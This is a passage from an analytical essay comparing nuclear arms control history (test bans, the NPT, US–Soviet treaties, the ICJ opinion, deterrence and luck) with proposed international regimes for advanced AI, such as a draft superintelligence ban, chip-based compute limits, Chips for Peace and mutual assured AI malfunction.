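In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and, in less than two weeks, finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests everywhere else. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests conducted so far were underground.

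A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests, and seismology has improved enough that few militarily useful explosions would now go unnoticed, but the treaty has never come into force. The United States and China signed it but have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 2026, American and Chinese officials met quietly to discuss American allegations that China had resumed testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

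### Why are there only nine nuclear states?

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had just given him a secret study that named eight likely newcomers by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had built a bomb by 1973. India tested one in 1974, and South Africa built six and later dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built one. Today the nuclear states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

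Keeping the number of nuclear states low matters because the number of pairs that could fight a nuclear war grows faster than the number of states. Nine states form 36 pairs, and 25 form 300. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but a single pair could start a nuclear war.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is an unequal bargain. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire the bomb and to accept IAEA safeguards, and in return could have civilian atomic technology. The treaty set no deadline for disarmament. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

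The treaty was weak at first, and Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence. He credits much of its later success to the measures governments took to reinforce it. After India's test, the countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on a list of items they would sell only under safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union discouraged their allies from building bombs, and the United States promised to defend its allies. Several countries that tried to build them anyway faced sanctions or attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025.

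This looks very little like the rule of law Clark and Sohn had in mind. West Germany could do without its own bomb partly because American bombs protected it, so the NPT relied on deterrence even as it replaced some of it. The enforcers chose their targets, and attacking Iraq or Syria was much less risky than attacking a great power.

Still, force and alliances cannot explain every case of restraint. Sweden, which was neutral and had the necessary industry, gave up its bomb programme without anyone threatening to invade. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb, and that the NPT helped by assuring each that its neighbours had made the same choice. The treaty's near-universal membership of 191 states also counts against Northrop's expectation that cultural differences would make a common rule on such a vital matter unworkable.

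### Limits on two arsenals

The NPT did not stop the two largest arsenals from growing. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with those in separate agreements.

| Agreement | Main limits | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Restricted missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers | The freeze expired in 1977; the United States left the treaty on defences in 2002 |
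| SALT II (1979) | Equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers | The US Senate never approved it |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads each under the treaty's counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Expired in February 2026 |

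SALT I restricted missile defences, though they kill nobody, because a country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first. Its rival would also build more missiles to get through. The restriction kept both countries vulnerable, which assured each that it could still retaliate. Schelling and other strategists had argued for this kind of stability, so SALT I was almost the opposite of a plan to replace deterrence with law.

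Inspection became much easier once Soviet policy changed. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments could not agree on seven inspections a year. By 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to end the arms race and was less afraid of what inspectors would see. The INF Treaty let Americans into Soviet missile bases, and New START later allowed each country 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026).

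Most of the reduction in warheads came after the Cold War began to wind down, so better relations probably caused both the treaties and the cuts. The treaties still helped, because inspections let each side verify how many missiles the other had, so neither needed to plan for the worst it could imagine.

The pandemic stopped New START inspections in 2020, the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow said it had offered to keep the limits on warheads for another year if the United States did the same, but received no answer (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí hạt nhân*). The American government wanted a new agreement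 that included China.

No binding limit on long-range missiles was in force between 1977, when the SALT I freeze expired, and 1994, when START I took effect. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) quotes the president of the UN General Assembly as saying that strategic arsenals were without binding limits for the first time since 1972, which overlooks this gap. For much of that gap, the United States and the Soviet Union stayed close to the SALT ceilings anyway, so the end of a treaty need not mean an immediate arms race. But they were still negotiating then, whereas Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, complained in September that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China since New START expired.

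The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but they set no limits on their arsenals. China has more than 600 warheads and the other two have over 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. An equal ceiling at China's level would require the United States and Russia to scrap nearly nine-tenths of their warheads, while one at their level would let China multiply its arsenal by eight. China has long insisted that the others make deep cuts before it negotiates. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi Jinping did not repeat this condition in his statement at Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether he has dropped it.

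### Is it legal to use the bomb?

None of these treaties says whether a country may use its nuclear weapons. In 1963 a Tokyo court ruled in a suit by survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that the attacks had violated international law as it stood in 1945, but it awarded no compensation. Falk, in *Toward a Legal Regime for Nuclear Weapons* (1983), wrote that Western lawyers had mostly kept quiet about whether using nuclear weapons was legal. Their governments relied on the weapons to offset the Soviet army, and a legal case against such useful weapons seemed futile.

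The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. In July 1996 the judges found, by eleven votes to three, that no universal rule prohibited the weapons as such. They split seven to seven on the main question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court concluded that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but that it could not say whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". Three of the seven dissenters objected because they thought using nuclear weapons was always illegal, so ten of the fourteen judges considered it at least generally illegal.

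The exception covers the situation where a government is most likely to use the bomb. An advisory opinion is also not binding. But the judges all agreed that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

The Marshall Islands tried to enforce that duty in 2014 by suing all nine nuclear states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so only those cases went ahead. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. It needed another casting vote to dismiss the British case.

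Countries without nuclear weapons then wrote the missing ban themselves. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN adopted in 2017, forbids its members to develop, test, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It has 75 parties and 26 other signatories, none of them a nuclear state. All nine nuclear states boycotted its first review conference in late 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make the weapons shameful to own. Its members also agreed to help people living near old test sites, and so far the treaty has done more for them than it has to stigmatize the weapons.

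Falk thought an intermediate set of legal restraints was worth having. But like Einstein, he thought no law could prevent the use of nuclear weapons as long as the world consisted of sovereign states.

### Deterrence, taboo, treaties and luck

Deterrence is the most obvious explanation for the absence of nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, and each had reason to fear that a direct attack would end in its own destruction. But deterrence has not prevented every attack on a nuclear-armed state. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized British territory in 1982, and Kimball says India struck infrastructure linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons in 2025.

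Deterrence also does not easily explain why nuclear states have not used the bomb on countries without nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without winning. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders had come to regard using the bomb as unthinkable for a civilised country, whatever its military value.

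Vietnam does not prove that a taboo prevented nuclear use, because nuclear weapons had little military value there. In a 1967 study for the Pentagon, American scientists concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would find few suitable targets in the jungle and might lead the other side to use them on American bases. The taboo may also be weaker among the public than Tannenwald hoped. When Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans in 2015 about an imaginary war with Iran, close to 60% approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. But answering a survey is much easier than ordering an attack, and presidents have been more reluctant than the respondents were.

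Treaties probably helped by reducing the number of nuclear states, giving rivals better information and letting their leaders communicate faster. They cannot be the main reason for the peace before 1963, because hardly any treaties existed then.

Luck mattered too. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer on board later recalled that the exhausted captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have questioned parts of this story.

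On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. Others would have had to decide on a launch, and ground radar would have shown nothing, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that Petrov saved the world single-handedly. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a tense time.

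Deterrence gives leaders a strong reason not to start a nuclear war on purpose. But it also requires them to keep weapons ready for retaliation, and both incidents suggest that this readiness makes a false alarm or a frightened captain so dangerous.

### What can 81 years without nuclear use prove?

If the risk of nuclear war has been the same every year, 81 years without one rule out only a yearly risk above about 3.6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At a yearly risk of 3.6%, the chance of going 81 years without nuclear war is about 5% (0.964⁸¹ ≈ 0.05).

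| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

Someone who thought in 1945 that yearly risks of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Starting the count in August 1949, when a second country acquired the bomb, weakens the evidence slightly and raises the limit to 3.8%.

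The risk was certainly not constant, and much of it may have come in a few weeks of crisis. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one in three was right and the war would have been nuclear, that crisis alone carried as much risk as 81 years at 0.5% a year. Since then, the hotline and smaller arsenals may have made such crises less likely or less deadly, but there have been too few to measure the effect.

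The record is also hard to interpret because a nuclear war might leave nobody to study it. If a thousand copies of the Earth in 1945 each faced a 3.6% yearly risk of a nuclear war that would kill everyone, about 51 would survive after 81 years, and historians on all of them would find an unbroken record of peace. If the risk were 0.1%, about 922 would survive, and their historians would find the same record. Some philosophers conclude that survivors can learn nothing about the risk from having survived. Others reply that survival is much more likely if the risk is low, so having survived is still evidence of a low risk.

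The problem is smaller if a nuclear war would leave many people alive. Suppose the yearly risk of war is 3.6% and each war kills half of the people who would otherwise be looking back, so that two wars would leave a quarter. About 22% of all those looking back would then see a record free of nuclear war, compared with 5% if wars killed none of them. If each war killed 99%, the figure would be 97%, and a clean record would be almost no evidence of safety.

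A war that destroyed one or two cities would have left billions of people to write about it, and none has happened. Historians can therefore learn more from these 81 years about the risk of a small nuclear war than about the risk of the war Einstein and Russell feared.

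## What international orders have been proposed for advanced AI?

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2019, extends Einstein and Russell's argument about atomic weapons to inventions in general. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks it has avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

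### Easy nukes

Nuclear bombs require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered a much easier way to make a nuclear bomb, such as passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out. No government could have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that people would have destroyed many cities, and that the survivors would have lived under constant police surveillance or with no government.

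His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
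- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are selfish, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many people can build the bomb. Suppose a million people could build one easily, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year. There would be ten attacks a year on average, and the chance of a year without one would be about 0.005%. If only nine governments could build the bomb, and each had the same chance of using it, the chance of a year without an attack would be about 99.99%. With a million people, the police would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attacks to reduce the yearly risk to 1%.

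An EA Forum entry traces an early version of the vulnerable world hypothesis to Russell's 1945 speech in the House of Lords. But Russell was worried about a few governments, which an authority with enough troops might have restrained. Clark and Sohn's Peace Force could have stopped an army, but it could not have stopped a student from making a nuclear weapon if all that took was a battery and other common materials. In that case, a world government would help only if it also watched nearly everybody.

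This makes the old objection about tyranny more serious. Bostrom replies that people who value living in a sovereign state may still reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative is as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. Einstein gave much the same answer. Both answers are incomplete because nobody knows how large the risks of tyranny and catastrophic war are.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it does not establish which technology is a black ball. Someone who uses it to support a treaty on AI must also argue that AI is one, either because it would help small groups cause mass death or because people would lose control of systems much more capable than themselves.

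He also describes cheaper protection against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. Most proposals for AI follow this approach by controlling the specialised chips that companies use to build the most advanced systems, rather than watching everyone.

### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An international authority would inspect projects, require audits and restrict how companies released their systems, but only above a certain level of capability or computing power. The company did not want to halt the development of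 superintelligence because it thought a halt would be risky and difficult to achieve.

OpenAI's proposed authority would inspect AI projects without owning them, an arrangement that Oppenheimer's group had thought inadequate for uranium. The IAEA also has little power over countries that already have the bomb, and in AI the equivalent countries are the United States and China. OpenAI's authority, by contrast, would inspect every large project, including those in these two countries. That would need the consent of the governments with most to lose, and OpenAI did not explain what the authority could do if one of them refused.

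António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also supported an agency like the IAEA for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) went further and proposed a short draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Later proposals fall into four groups, which differ most in who would have to agree and who would act against a violator.

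| Approach | Who must join | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The United States and China first, then nearly every other country | A joint technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services | Members, through sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes |
| International control | Every country able to build the most advanced AI | The international body and its members | Members, against anyone who builds such AI outside the body |
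| Non-proliferation bargain | The countries that supply AI chips, then those that want them | National regulators, a central organisation and fellow members | The suppliers, by cutting off chips |
| Deterrence | Nobody | Each rival's intelligence services | Each rival, through sabotage |

### A ban on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each.

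They report that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and they argue that no government should accept such a risk. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers learn how to make it pursue the goals they intend, which could take decades. They add that the halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The federalists made the same argument for universality, but about armies instead of AI companies.

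A modern AI model is an enormous set of numbers, which computers adjust during training. The draft limits the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that anyone may use for this:

- Below 10²² operations, nobody needs permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must disclose its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.
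- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10²³.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it, and the draft would let people keep using them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed treating unauthorised uranium mining as an attempt to build atomic weapons.

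### Finding the chips

Operations are hard to count from outside, so inspectors would look for chips. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, would have to be in a declared building under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would give the technical body a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers and update it every 90 days. They would also report each transfer two weeks in advance. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

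The table combines the authors' estimates of how fast a cluster could train a model with their timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
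| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls just before the owner could finish an illegal training run. The largest cluster, however, could finish one on the first morning. The proposal relies on such large sites being hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a small city and satellites can see them. Article V of the draft gives governments only 120 days to register everything, which conflicts with the two years that the paper's timetable allows for clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

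Monitoring the chips would also involve checking what they do. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could make a cluster almost useless for training while still letting it run finished models. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

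### Why ban research?

Limits on chips would not last if training became more efficient. By one estimate, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in about 4.2 years. Sixteen chips could then train it in a week without anyone's permission.

The draft therefore bans research into more efficient general-purpose training, faster AI chips and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Each government would punish violations in its own country. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor.

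The ban on research is probably the weakest part of the plan. A data centre can be detected through its power supply, but the paper concedes that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue some lines of research unnoticed. The plan relies partly on informers, whom members would have to protect from retaliation and offer asylum. Northrop would have asked whether researchers accepted the ban, since their cooperation would matter more than the public's.

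### Who could inspect China, or the United States?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body.

Suppose American satellites photograph an undeclared building in western China that looks like a data centre. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, which would oblige China to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China can block it. China can presumably also block a finding that it has violated the agreement. The United States could do the same to protect an American who had hidden chips in Nevada.

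Under Article XII of the draft, on "Protective Actions", a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre, after trying gentler measures if there is time. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured response. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but either of the two most important countries can veto its conclusion. The draft therefore leaves each of them to judge the other's conduct and decide whether to attack, much as Kellogg's version of self-defence did in 1928.

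The draft probably accepts this because neither government would join a body that could send inspectors into its military bases against its will, and both would keep spying whatever the treaty said. The draft makes that spying more useful by giving both governments everything the technical body learns. It is best understood as an arms control agreement between two great powers, combined with a ban for everyone else.

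Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If they tried to build superintelligence, they would face sanctions and finally force. The proposal justifies force under Article 51 of the UN Charter, interpreting the right of self-defence as allowing pre-emptive action. But the article's text requires an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The members' promise to tolerate one another's air strikes would not bind the country they bombed. The Security Council could authorise an attack, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto it.

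A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and the others could still attack it later. North Korea left the NPT and built a bomb despite sanctions, so the proposal also mentions stronger options. The United States and China might install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. The switches would let either side punish cheating without a war, but also cripple the other by surprise.

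### Six stages and two objections

The obvious objection is that no government would sign this, and the authors agree that the political will does not exist. Their reply is that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that cheaper steps could come first. They sketch six stages:

1. The two governments issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
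2. They set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential reports each year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test inspection methods on each other.
4. The full agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the pause to work on controlling superintelligence and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. Governments allow superintelligence once they have solutions.

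Like the 1963 hotline, the first two stages would be useful even if the rest never happened. But delay weakens the later stages. The paper said in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much of the research towards superintelligence themselves. Once models can do that, inspectors must check who is training new models and also what people ask finished ones to do, which is much harder.

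Critics also fear that tracking researchers and centralising chips would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because the first people to build an obedient superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten, might gain unrivalled power. This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects developers to succeed in controlling superintelligence, but it gives less support to Scher and colleagues' own case because they expect developers to fail.

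*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second design, which aims to reduce the need for police by building the limits into the hardware. Chips might be built to stop at a set number of operations, or to stop working unless their owner obtained a new licence. An expert panel would lower the limits as training became more efficient. If this worked, a great power's chips would stop without anyone having to use force against it. The paper acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready. Governments would also have to agree on who issued the licences, and whoever did so could switch off much of another country's economy.

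### The public appeal

Support for a ban extends well beyond research institutes. Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it could be safe. The signatories included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

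In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called in the magazine Persuasion for a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Miotti argues that an international prohibition is "the only solution", because nobody has a technical method for controlling such AI. Under this proposal, the United States would pass a domestic ban and then build a coalition of countries that do the same. Members would monitor data centres and chip factories, and respond to countries outside the coalition with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

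Like Reves and Russell, Miotti uses the word "only", so he has to rule out every other way of reducing the risk, and he does not have the space to do so. To the objection that Washington and Beijing will not cooperate, he replies that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The NPT dates from 1968, however, so it cannot explain why nobody used one in the first 23 of those years. It also failed to stop four more countries from building bombs. The world has survived those failures, but if Miotti is right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single failure to prevent its development.

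### One laboratory for the world

Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, an international authority would have done the dangerous work itself. The closest equivalent for AI is *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks.) They proposed a highly secure institution that alone could develop advanced AI. Member states would fund it, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI projects. Companies could still build AI for narrow purposes.

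Such a monopoly would have two advantages over national laboratories with inspectors. Any other large project would be illegal whatever its purpose, and the institution could proceed slowly because it would have no rival. In 1946 neither government was willing to trust such an authority with its security, and the 2023 plan explicitly leaves aside whether governments would agree to a moratorium.

Scher and colleagues object that an international laboratory would not know how to control superintelligence any better than a company does. They would accept a globally monitored project later, once researchers had solved that problem. A supporter could reply that a joint laboratory is the best place to solve it, but its members would then have to stop it from building superintelligence before anyone could control it. They would also have to prevent its directors or host country from using the most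 powerful technology in the world against everyone else. Einstein and Sohn faced a similar difficulty when they proposed to give the UN atomic bombs.

The 1946 plan has also become a political slogan. Guerreschi, an activist who founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in 2024, wants the American and Chinese presidents to jointly lead a treaty, and he hopes to persuade Trump through people around him such as J. D. Vance and Steve Bannon. The treaty would have to prevent superintelligence and serious misuse, and reduce the concentration of power and wealth. In an appeal for funds written around the start of 2026, he lists prominent people who have spoken well of the Baruch Plan, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, though he quotes Bengio as calling it only "an important avenue to explore".

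Guerreschi says he has learned from the mistakes of 1946 and has a better way to make treaties. His appeal gives more detail on how to reach the president than on an authority that would own laboratories or chips. Both seem to matter, since Baruch had the president's support and still failed.

### Chips in return for promises

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, took Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech as a loose model for AI. Members would make three commitments:

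- They would regulate the most advanced AI at home, under common standards that dealt only with catastrophic risks.
- The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits with others, for example through cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, or cash.
- They would work together to keep dangerous systems, and the chips to build them, away from countries that stayed outside.

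The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the supply chain for advanced chips. Most other countries could join if they accepted the terms. Governments would write the common standards into their own laws. Experts from a central organisation would check that they complied, as IAEA inspectors do, and members would assess one another. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and software.

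This plan has a practical advantage over a universal ban because it could start without China. Einstein had also been willing to start without the Soviet Union, but he wanted no penalty for staying out, whereas O'Keefe's plan relies on such a penalty to hold the group together. China has good reason to see the plan as an attempt to keep it behind, and it is already building its own chip industry. O'Keefe left open whether membership should be limited to democracies, and noted that China had shown some interest in preventing a catastrophe.

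He recognised other problems. Advanced chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so cutting off a country's supply would damage its ordinary economy more. A member might also take its share of the benefits and then leave, so giving members access to models, which suppliers can withdraw, would be safer than giving them the chips. The plan also works best if private companies build the most advanced AI, because governments are less likely to regulate their own military projects strictly. He suggested only that inspection, peer review and pressure from powerful members might together be enough. But expulsion is no threat to the United States, which supplies much of what the other members would lose.

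The United States tried to divide the world this way on its own in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on AI chip exports that sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, a large middle group faced limits, and countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy nothing. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Countries considering whether to make promises in exchange for chips would want more assurance than a regulation that the next president can cancel.

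Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager adapt the NPT more directly in *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. They compare several ways of governing a powerful military technology and conclude that the only multilateral method with a strong historical precedent is non-proliferation combined with norms of use. Countries that have the technology keep it from spreading and accept rules on how they use it. Both the leading states and the states that go without the technology have to agree to this. As with the NPT, the states without it would rely on inspectors to check their neighbours, and the leading states would do most of the enforcing.

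The main objection to a bargain that lets the leading countries continue developing advanced AI is that it is unfair. India refused to join the NPT partly because the treaty let five countries keep their bombs, and AI promises far greater economic gains than bombs do. Defenders can reply that nearly every state accepted an unequal nuclear treaty because the alternative was more nuclear neighbours. That reply works if the danger comes from the number of countries with advanced AI, but the bargain does not remove the danger if a single leading country could lose control of its own system.

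### Sabotage instead of law

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that a country with a large enough lead in AI could dominate the others. To prevent this, its rivals would sabotage its project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Since every country can expect this, none gains by racing for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and says it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

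The arrangement requires no signed agreement, court or inspectors. The paper recommends that governments make it more stable, for example by explaining in advance what they would attack and by building data centres away from cities. It also calls for efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, in which rivals have a common interest.

This is close to Schelling's disarmed world, with data centres in place of bomb factories. The threat of attack protects both countries if each can recognise a dangerous project early and knows what to hit.

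Critics doubt that this is true of AI. In the Cold War, a government had to recognise a nuclear attack and then retaliate. With AI, it would have to recognise a project that might become dangerous and strike first. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real attempt at dominance. Its rival's spies raise the alarm about a dangerous project 90% of the time and about a harmless one 5% of the time. On average, they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones. If the rival attacked after every alarm, slightly more than half of its attacks would hit harmless projects. The victim might have nuclear weapons and would know that it had done nothing wrong.

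A supporter can answer that early sabotage would be mild and hard to trace, and that rivals could reduce mistakes by letting each other see more. But the surest way to reduce mistakes would be regular inspections and agreed limits on training, which are the main provisions of the draft ban. The draft, in turn, would gather chips into a few declared places, partly so that other countries could disable them quickly.

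## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI hold?

Most of these plans assume that governments could find and count AI chips much as inspectors account for uranium. That depends on how alike the two technologies are, which scholars have debated for roughly ten years. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz found that the writers regularly noted large differences between the two technologies but used the comparison anyway.

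The table compares them on seven features that made nuclear agreements possible or hard.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Detectability | Large plants and radioactive material | Large data centres are visible; small ones and software are not |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | Anyone who has the file can copy a finished model |
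| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine and research | Nearly every industry |
| Speed of change | Decades | Months |
| Shared demonstration of harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing on that scale |

### Is a chip like uranium?

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter more than the similarities, but they accept that both depend on particular physical inputs. Building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and training an advanced model requires specialised chips.

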